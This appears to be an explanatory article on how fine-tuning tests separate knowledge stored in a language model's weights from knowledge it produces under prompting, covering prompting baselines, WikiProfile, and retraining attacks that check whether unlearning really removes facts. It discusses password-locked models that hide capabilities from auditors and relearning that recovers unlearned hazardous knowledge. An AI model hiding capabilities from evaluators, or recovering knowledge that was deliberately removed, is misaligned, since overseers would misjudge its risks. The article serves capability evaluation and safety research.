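# Using fine-tuning to separate latent from accessible knowledge in language models

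## What it means for a model to hold knowledge it does not show

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. When it gets a factual question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it. To find out, researchers often train the model a little further on a small set of questions and answers, then measure how much its score rises on other questions. A large rise after little training suggests that the model already had the knowledge. The strength of this evidence depends on how they run the test and on what else a little training can change in a model.

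### How facts get into a model

Most of a model's training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model can continue "James Frida Zhu is a native of" well only if its weights somehow encode the birthplace, so the model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text.

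Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented the name in *How do language models learn facts?*, where they followed this process in small models. They generated biographies of made-up people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and trained an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on them. The model quickly learned the general statistics, such as how common each city is as a birthplace. Its performance then plateaued at the level a model could reach with no information about any individual. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. The model began to link particular names to particular attributes only after the plateau.

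Zucchet and colleagues rely on earlier work to explain how a model recalls a fact about a person. The first attention layer combines the parts of a name into a representation of the person. The feed-forward layers then act roughly as a database, with that representation as the key, and the last attention layer selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. If this is right, a model can store a fact in its feed-forward layers and still fail to produce it when the phrasing of a question does not trigger the lookup.

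Storage is also a matter of degree. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining. Knowledge of these facts built up through many small updates, each of which decayed unless the text repeated the fact. The model examined in *LMEnt* (2025) kept both learning and forgetting facts as pretraining continued. A rare fact could well leave a trace that is too weak to outrank likelier-sounding answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) provides some direct evidence of this, finding that the correct answer was often among a model's top-ranked tokens even when its output was "unsure".

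### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report these scores as if they were capabilities. Whether they are is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) claims only that its scores reflect observed performance rather than underlying competence. That seems the right way to interpret any benchmark score, since it counts the answers that one grading rule accepted when the questions were asked in one way.

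How a question is asked can affect whether a model answers it correctly. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question, such as "Translate English to French" followed by "cheese". A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the question, such as "sea otter" with its French equivalent. The model's weights stay the same in both cases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. A few solved trivia questions are unlikely to contain the answers to thousands of others, so GPT-3 probably already held some of the facts it failed to give in the zero-shot test.

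Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights. It is a stronger tool than prompting, but its results are more ambiguous because it can both get a model to show knowledge it already has (elicitation) and add new information to the weights (teaching). The performance gap is the difference between the score after fine-tuning and the best score from prompting alone. The main difficulty is determining how much of a given gap comes from elicitation and how much from teaching.

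### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

Accessible knowledge is information that a model reliably produces under ordinary prompting, without further training. Latent knowledge is information that the weights contain but that the model does not reliably produce under ordinary prompting. Both definitions require a clearer account of what counts as "ordinary", since a model can answer anything with enough help in the prompt.

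*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. Under its definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could look the answers up.

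One consequence is that showing possession is much easier than showing its absence. A single good prompt settles the matter in favour, whereas a hundred failed prompts leave open that the next one would have worked. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know the prompt that brings it out. (They went on to build models with capabilities hidden behind a password, to see whether fine-tuning would recover them.)

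They also note that their definition excludes capabilities that no prompt elicits but that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Latent knowledge is defined more broadly here. If no prompt elicits a fact, but the model produces it after training on ten examples of other facts, that fact is a candidate for latent knowledge, even though the model did not "possess" it in their sense. The dictionary condition still applies to the fine-tuning data, because a training set that contains the test answers is also a dictionary. The test therefore needs held-out facts, which neither appear in the training data nor follow from it.

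*Inside-Out* (2025) offers evidence, apart from fine-tuning results, that models hold such knowledge. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some method of scoring candidate answers from the model's internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than every method that relies on the model's outward behavior. In all three models tested, scoring from internal states found more knowledge than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, which is large, though three models are a small sample.

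### The same distinction in memory research

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before it arose in language models. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what they can retrieve at a given moment. They read word lists to 929 high-school students, giving the name of a category before each word or small group of words that belonged to it, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half wrote them on sheets that listed the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students given category names recalled an average of 19.8 more words, or 126% more, than the other students.

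Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions and were treated differently only from the moment of recall, so the extra words must already have been in memory. A student who sees "weapons" might just guess "bomb", so Tulving and Pearlstone checked for guessing on the list with the smallest reliable difference. On that list, students given category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them. Lucky guesses would have added only about 0.16 correct words, and the actual difference in correct words was about ten times that. The category names therefore worked like a reasonable prompt, helping students retrieve words without supplying them.

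Fine-tuning is not quite like a cue, though, because it alters the store as well as the retrieval. A closer precedent is the method of the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885). He considered a poem that someone has learned by heart and half a year later cannot recall at all, fragments aside. If the person learns it again, the second learning takes noticeably less time or fewer repetitions than the first, so something of the poem must have survived. The usual measure is the proportion of work saved,

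$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the time the first learning took and $L_t$ the time needed to relearn the material after a delay $t$. If relearning takes as long as learning did, $Q$ is 0; if nothing has faded, $Q$ is 1. For his own lists of nonsense syllables after 24 hours, Ebbinghaus found 0.337, a saving of about a third.

Ebbinghaus observed that relearning the old poem is also faster than learning a *similar new poem* of the same length, which guards against the possibility that the learner has merely become better at memorizing verse. For language models, the equivalent control is a reference model, a comparable model that is known to lack the facts and is given the same fine-tuning. One standard objection to Ebbinghaus' method, listed in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023), is that people improve for a while simply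 because they are getting used to the procedure. Models get used to test formats in much the same way.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Ebbinghaus knew that he had once learned his material, while a researcher testing a language model often cannot tell whether a fact was in the pretraining text. Ebbinghaus also relearned the same items he measured, whereas a fine-tuning test on held-out facts trains on some items and measures others, so it depends on the effect of training carrying over from one fact to another.

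### The inference, and an example

The argument from a fine-tuning result to latent knowledge runs as follows:

1. Before further training, the model's score was low.
2. A small amount of training raised the score.
3. So little training cannot have supplied the knowledge.
4. Therefore the knowledge was already in the model's weights.

A careful tester can measure the scores correctly, so almost all the risk of error is in the claim that so little training could not have added the knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues offer some support for this claim, having found that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts because training on new individuals quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones. However, their models were very small, and facts that are hard to add may still have been added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable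 Predictors*, point out that elicitation and teaching can start from identical zero-shot scores and that both can improve accuracy as data is added. Since scores alone don't separate the two, the paper proposes counting the bits of generalizable information that a model takes from its training labels.

An invented case makes the trouble concrete. A tester has 100 questions about minor rivers, each asking what body of water the river flows into. Zero-shot, the model gets 40 right. With five solved examples in the prompt it gets 55. The tester then fine-tunes it on 300 questions about *other* rivers, and it gets 80. The performance gap is 25 points, not 40, because prompting had already secured 15 of them without changing a single weight. At least three things could explain those 25 points:

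- **Stored facts surfaced.** The pretraining text mentioned these rivers, the weights kept a trace, and training on similar questions made the lookup work more reliably. A reference model would then gain little from the same 300 questions.
- **New facts taught.** The training questions gave something away. Perhaps they showed that nearly every river in one province drains into the same lake, and 25 of the test rivers are in that province. A reference model would gain about as much.
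- **Test format learned.** The model had been giving the local name of a lake where the answer key had the English one, or wrapping the right name in a paragraph that the grader rejected. Training fixed the form of its answers. A reference model would not expose this, having no correct answers to reformat, but someone who reread the old answers by hand would.

If the training questions gave the answers away, even this little training could have supplied the knowledge, and the argument fails. If the gain came from better formatting, the facts were in the weights, as the argument concludes, but they were probably accessible all along and the grading had undercounted them. These explanations can also combine. Of the 25 points, 12 might come from stored facts, 5 from the province with the lake and 8 from better formatting. The 25 is also a net figure, so the model may have gained 30 correct answers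 and lost 5.

### Why the difference matters

Whether a dangerous capability is latent or absent affects who could misuse a model. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability, while having to teach the model a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. Two models with the same low score on questions about pathogens could therefore pose quite different risks once anyone can fine-tune them. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a developer who fails to elicit a capability may underestimate the model's potential for harm and deploy it on that basis.

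When a model stops answering after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, the knowledge may be gone or the model may only have stopped producing it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which unlearning techniques merely hid capabilities. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this distinction in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. Use of the other rules soon fell from about half of the cases to almost none. Yet the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in the context, and the internal representations behind this ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a model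 pretrained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language. Neither experiment tested an unlearning method on a large model, but both show that a model can stop producing something long before it loses the underlying representation.

The remedy for an ordinary factual error depends on its cause. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that answers incorrectly may lack the fact, in which case the developer needs a larger model or more pretraining data. Or the model may hold the fact but fail to recall it, in which case more data of the same kind probably won't help, and changes to later training are more likely to. On the paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, as measured by prompting alone, so most of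 their remaining errors would be failures of recall.

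## Measuring what prompting alone can reach

A weak prompt inflates the performance gap, because any points that a better prompt would have gained count as gains from fine-tuning. Suppose the tester with the 100 river questions had told the model to answer only when certain, and it had declined half of them. The gain from fine-tuning would have looked very large, though much of it would have come from stopping the model from declining. A baseline can also be too high, for instance if the prompt contains hints, or if the tester tries 200 prompts on the test questions and keeps the highest-scoring one, whose score is partly luck.

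### Wording

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a prompt that hints at the answer. In earlier work on the positions people hold, the prompt "x is elected y" produced more correct answers than "x has the position of y". But "elected" favours answers like "president" over answers like "professor", so some of the improvement may come from the hint. A prompt can also fail to specify which fact is wanted. To get Peter Grünberg's birth year, a tester gave the small open model Llama2-7B the prompt "Peter Grünberg was born in", and it continued with "Munich in 1939". A grader that searches the next ten tokens for "1939" accepts this answer, but one that checks only the first word rejects it.

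The average effect of wording is less clear. Wu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that prompts with the same meaning produce different answers. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stay close to the source text with conversational rewordings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons across 13 models. These findings can both be right, because Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which can match even if a model answers some questions only in one wording and others only in the other. They had also removed ambiguous questions, which would exclude anything like "was born in". Wording is therefore unlikely to have much effect on an average over many clear questions, but it can still change whether a model appears to know a particular fact.

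Telling a model that it may abstain can lower its score more. The prompt in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and one of its two solved examples had that answer. LLaMA3-70B correctly answered 11.2% of questions about frequently mentioned entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers then discarded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and had the model continue from there. This raised the score to 23.0% without changing the weights.

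If someone had instead fine-tuned this model on answers that never included "unsure" and reached 23%, the whole gap of about 12 points could have come from removing the option to abstain. The effect varies a lot between models (Mistral-7B rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%). Some of the recovered answers are presumably guesses. The simplest precaution is to treat abstention the same way before and after fine-tuning.

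### Examples in the prompt

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by prompting with only a list of names and answers, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer that the numbers are birth years and continue with 1879. The method needs many examples because they must convey the question as well as the format. Llama2-7B gave Grünberg's birth year as 2007 after one example and correctly as 1939 after four.

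On a larger set of Nobel laureates, accuracy rose as the researchers added examples to the prompt, and it depended less on which examples they drew. They settled on 50 examples. The highest-scoring models needed the fewest examples to get close to their final accuracy, so a prompt with only a few will tend to understate the weaker models' accuracy most. Fine-tuning may then seem to uncover the most knowledge in those weaker models.

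The choice of examples matters too. When Wu and colleagues replaced 40 people in a list of 200 laureates with invented ones, the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to the others' correct birth years barely changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong years, those probabilities fell sharply. Wrong examples seem to do less harm when the prompt also states the question. With "was born in" between each name and year, Llama2-7B correctly gave 1939 for Grünberg even after two false examples, probably because it needed the examples only for the format.

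Across four open models and 12 types of fact, the bare list drew out 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts collected automatically. This comparison slightly overstates the list's advantage, because the researchers picked three prompts of each kind at random from an earlier collection, and a tester who looked for the best prompt would probably have done better than 45%. Much of the advantage also came from format. When the models only had to rank 100 candidate answers, the list's lead over the human prompts shrank from 16 points to 7, with scores of 78% and 71%.

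The method leaves out the wording between names and answers, but this is not why it works. When Wu and colleagues restored the wording for one type of fact, the original broadcaster of a programme, and kept the number of examples the same, the results changed little. A tester can therefore get most of the benefit by adding more examples to an ordinary prompt. In almost every pair of models that Wu and colleagues tested, the chat version, trained to follow instructions in conversation, scored lower than the original pretrained model, so a tester who uses only the chat version may set the baseline too low.

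### Reasoning before the answer

A tester can also let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Some models are specially trained to do this, which is usually called thinking, and others will do it if the prompt asks. It helps a great deal even with plain facts that don't seem to need reasoning, such as where a band first played. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 met Calderon and colleagues' standard for knowing a fact (described below) in 61.8% of cases without thinking. Adding the facts it knew only with thinking raised the figure to 84.1%, so a baseline without thinking would have missed more than 20 percentage points.

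Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to hit the right one. It might let the model derive the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club. Or the intermediate text might help the model retrieve something it had already stored.

More variety would make at least one correct answer more likely, but it would not make a model correct *consistently*. In models specially trained to reason, thinking improved both. With reasoning, the three larger of the four Gemma 3 models tested answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer reliably. These are open models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. Most fine-tuning studies use small open models of roughly this kind, so their baselines should include runs both with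 and without reasoning. Derived answers belong in the baseline as much as retrieved ones, because the model produced both without further training. The difference matters only for claims that the particular fact was stored.

### Repeated sampling

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so asking the same question again can bring a different answer. If the chance of a correct answer on one try is $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries is

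$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $k = 50$ this is about 40% when $p$ is 1% and about 92% when $p$ is 5%. Fifty tries can therefore bring out an answer that the model rarely gives, which is useful for finding weak traces of a fact. But they are just as likely to bring out a correct guess. If a river could plausibly flow into any of 20 lakes, a model with no information about which is correct, guessing evenly, is right 5% of the time, so it will probably name the correct lake at least once in 50 tries.

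The rate of correct answers is better evidence. When asked which lake a river flows into, a model that guessed evenly among the plausible lakes would be right two or three times out of 50, so 15 correct answers would be hard to put down to luck. But models don't guess evenly. A model that names the region's largest lake whenever it is unsure might do so 40 times out of 50, which looks like firm knowledge if the river does flow into that lake. The tester can check by asking about nearby rivers that flow elsewhere. If the model names the same lake just as often for them, its correct answers are weak evidence that it has stored the fact.

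*Inside-Out* shows how large this problem can be. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Taking the most probable token at every step answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the most frequent answer reached 22.0%, and the best selection method they tried, a classifier that uses the model's internal states, reached 23.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3% by picking a correct answer whenever the thousand included one. So for about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a correct answer that the classifier failed to pick. The researchers suggest that such answers could be guesses, and counting all of them as knowledge would make the baseline far too high.

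Failing to find an answer is not conclusive either. By the formula above, an answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, so an answer that never appears is probably less likely than that. But for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced a correct answer. At least in models of this size, some knowledge seems unreachable with any realistic amount of sampling.

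### Scoring answers by their probability

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can look for the correct answer among them instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* proposes measuring this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the $k$ most probable tokens. In its example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. An ordinary test would mark the model wrong, but Hits@k can count the question as a hit when $k$ is above 1.

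The numbers are striking. With the prompt that allowed "unsure", LLaMA3-8B answered 9.8% of the questions about frequent DBpedia entities correctly. Its Hits@k on them was 48.3% for $k = 5$ and 90.5% for $k = 100$. (The paper's text quotes 57.9% for $k = 5$, which is higher than any value for this model in its own table.)

The figures for large $k$ are hard to trust, though. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "ter" would count for any answer that contains "Peter" or "Manchester". With 100 tokens, accidental matches must be common. The results for questions about books also look odd, since LLaMA3-8B scored 67.8% at $k = 100$ on the most popular titles while LLaMA3-70B, almost nine times its size, scored 44.2%. The paper takes such results to mean that larger models don't necessarily have richer memories, but the measure could also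 reflect something other than memory. Scoring the tokens for each question against the answer to a *different* question of the same type would give a rate of accidental matches, and only hits above that rate would be evidence of knowledge.

The ranking measure in *Inside-Out* is more careful. For a question $q$ and a method $S$ of scoring answers, the researchers pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$ and compute

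$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The correct answer had the higher probability in three of the eight pairs, so $K_q$ was 0.375. When the researchers instead showed the model each candidate and measured how likely it was to call the answer true, $K_q$ rose to 0.625. The classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

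Asking the model to judge candidates was the best external method for every model and type of question, so a baseline that only has the model produce answers can be too low. Even with this method included, the gap between internal and external scoring averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The classifier had an advantage that no prompt has, because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires internal scoring to beat *every* external method, but the researchers could test only a few, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

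### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may come out if the prompt resembles the training text in which the fact first appeared. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, tests this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. Because it needs only a model's answers, it can include commercial models whose weights are private. They tested 13 models, each with and without thinking.

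One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of its ten questions test whether the model has *encoded* the fact, meaning that it is stored in the weights. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Four more questions test whether the model *knows* the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one formal and one conversational wording in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

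Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q},$$

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or impossible to grade. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions.

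| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In their August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them (25–33% in the paper's introduction), and could not recall 11–12% even with thinking. Most of the small Gemma models' failures, by contrast, were on facts they had not encoded. A gap in a small model may therefore have a different cause from a gap of the same size in a large model.

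In the specially trained models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mostly helps with retrieval. They acknowledge that derivation would partly produce the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would reason from. But retrieval is the simpler explanation, because each question concerns a single stated fact and requires no chain of steps.

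A weak prompting baseline underestimates a model's knowledge most when the facts are rare. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. But it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most visited.

### Whether the definitions create the gap

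One objection to WikiProfile is that it counts a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as known only if the model passes all four knowledge questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six questions would pass at least one of the two encoding questions in 99% of cases and all four knowledge questions in about 66%. This 33-point gap is about the same as GPT-5's, even though the knowledge questions are no harder for this hypothetical model than the encoding questions.

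A real model's results on the same fact are not independent, so the rules alone should produce less than this. GPT-5's scores still suggest that the strict standard for knowledge accounts for a good part of the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions, which ask for the item mentioned later in the text, on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It passed both reverse questions on 74%, and all four questions on about 65%. So it failed at least one direct question on about 17% of its encoded facts, and failed only reverse questions on roughly another 18%, a weakness known as the reversal curse. For someone who asks only in the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact, the gap is about half the headline figure. Even the 17% is a little inflated, since the model had to pass both wordings of the direct question.

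The measure of encoding is more robust. Each pass requires a majority of the graded answers to be correct, so one lucky guess is not enough. Calderon and colleagues also raised the threshold from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, and the strongest models still passed for almost all of the facts. The passage a model reads could make an answer easy to guess, but the researchers tried to select answers that it does not give away. The smallest Gemma model read the same passages and reproduced only 14% of the facts, which suggests that they succeeded. A stronger model could infer more from the same text, so some guessing may remain.

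Other checks concern the measurement more than the definitions. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Three ways of handling partly correct answers gave similar results, and reverse questions remained harder when the researchers compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks make the numbers reliable but don't remove the effect of requiring four passes.

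A fine-tuning test can be compared with either of two baselines. Fine-tuning could reveal a lot of stored knowledge in a model like GPT-5 if the baseline is bare questions, but it could add at most about five points on these facts if the baseline prompts include the opening of the article. That opening is a fair prompt by the dictionary condition, since it doesn't contain the answer. But only someone who already has the article can write such a prompt, whereas a fine-tuning test needs no text about the particular fact. It makes sense to report both baselines. The results are also limited to WikiProfile, which covers only facts from Wikipedia, many of them fairly prominent.

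### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Comparing a five-example prompt with fine-tuning on 300 examples changes both how the model uses the examples and how many it gets. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) kept the number the same by giving each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. They tested seven models from the open OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. They repeated each comparison with ten different draws of examples.

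On test items similar to the examples, the two methods gave similar results. The researchers also used sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. Fine-tuning was often better on these pairs. With examples from one dataset, its lead was about 11 percentage points at 13 billion parameters, but the two methods were roughly level at 30 billion. Results varied widely between draws of examples, so a single run of either method could show a gap that another run would not.

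The score also depended on when the researchers stopped training. Even fairly small models seemed to handle the difficult sentence pairs well if the researchers chose the stopping point by performance on those pairs, but only the largest did if they chose it by performance on ordinary items. Choosing the stopping point on the test questions therefore gives fine-tuning an advantage over prompting, unless the prompt was also chosen that way. Testers should use a separate set of questions to choose both the stopping point and the prompt.

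These were yes-or-no judgments about sentences, so the results may not carry over to recalling facts. But they show that a gap can appear under matched conditions without any stored fact behind it. For the river questions, a matched test would put as many of the 300 training examples as possible into the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues could not include many examples, because 32 from one of their datasets already exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens. River names and lakes are much shorter, so all 300 examples could fit in the prompt of a model that accepts several thousand tokens.

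## Building a fine-tuning test that cannot teach the answers

A fine-tuning test should train a model on some facts and score it on held-out ones, so that the training data cannot supply the answers. The river questions should also leave out any province where nearly every river drains into the same lake, because the model could learn that lake from the training questions and give it as the answer to the held-out ones.

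Some subjects cannot meet this condition. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the correct sums for 57 additions and then checking it on 24 others. If the model also gets those 24 right, the manual interprets this as the model having relearned arithmetic. The model could do so without having stored any of the 24 sums. Dates and birthplaces suit the test better because the model can't use a rule to work out one from another.

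### Splitting the facts into T and V

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They define removal strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed that fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the WHO had been founded in 1949 and the pretraining text had said so.

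Formally, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the weights are no help at all in working out the answer. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history knows that the WHO is not a million years old, and no unlearning method could be expected to remove that.

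Nobody can compute how much information about a set of facts remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" estimates it with an attack. The paper splits the facts at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V, and applies unlearning to both. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V, a procedure called retraining on T (RTT). If unlearning taught the model a general habit of not giving such facts, training on T should weaken that habit for V too. Since T contains no information about V, any accuracy on V above guessing must come from information that was already in the weights.

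High accuracy on V means that the weights still contain the information, provided T and V are independent. Accuracy near chance makes it likely that the information was removed but does not prove it, because a different attack might have recovered it.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. One, Years, consists of major events of the 20th century and their dates. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model date the release of Pac-Man. The second dataset groups the subjects of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, into ten categories that share little information. They trained on four of these categories, tested on one, and used the other five to check that unlearning had left the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

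The third, WMDP-Deduped, took extensive filtering to make its questions independent. The original WMDP benchmark covers knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems, and it contains near-duplicates, such as two almost identical questions about one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The researchers removed questions that tested a skill and questions whose wording or answer was too similar to another's. This cut 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785. They acknowledge that most of the discarded questions were probably fine, but a looser filter would have let fine-tuning on some questions teach the answers to others.

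Random Birthdays avoids leakage because it pairs randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years. But no model has seen these people in pretraining, so the researchers first had to teach the model the birthdays through fine-tuning.

### How much retraining recovered

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable while keeping other text probable. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

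Their measure of success is the recovery rate,

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after RTT}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format raises both scores. On the three datasets of pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, so most of the facts that the models had stopped giving were still in the weights.

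The ratio does have a flaw, which some invented scores make clear. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 66% after retraining and the original reaches 75%, for a recovery rate of 88%. The questions have four options, so a model with no information would get about 25% by guessing, and its recovery rate would still be 25/75, or 33%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

$$\frac{66-25}{75-25} = 82\%$$

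for the first model and 0% for the guesser. The correction is small when recovery is high and large when it is low.

Subtracting chance makes a big difference to more recent results. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran RTT on newer unlearning methods with Llama 3.1 8B. On Years, the original model scored 68.4% without retraining. After unlearning with RMU and retraining, it reached 64.3%, much as in 2024. After unlearning with the most resistant of the newer combinations and retraining, it reached only 30.9%. That is 45% of the original score, but only about 14% once chance is subtracted from both scores. The 88% figure therefore applies to the methods of 2024. The new method also deliberately makes its changes where retraining is slow to reverse them, so a low recovery might mean that the facts are gone or that this test no longer reaches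 them.

The results were different on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly all of the birthday questions correctly, 35% is only a little above chance, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about any test that relies on invented facts. Such facts are the easiest to make independent of each other, but they may not behave like the facts a tester cares about.

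RTT did recover the information with an earlier version of the same dataset, which accidentally contained a few names that appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery under the two methods disappeared. It isn't obvious why, since a second birthday for the same name does not give away the first. But if a few duplicates can reverse a result, testers should check for them before training.

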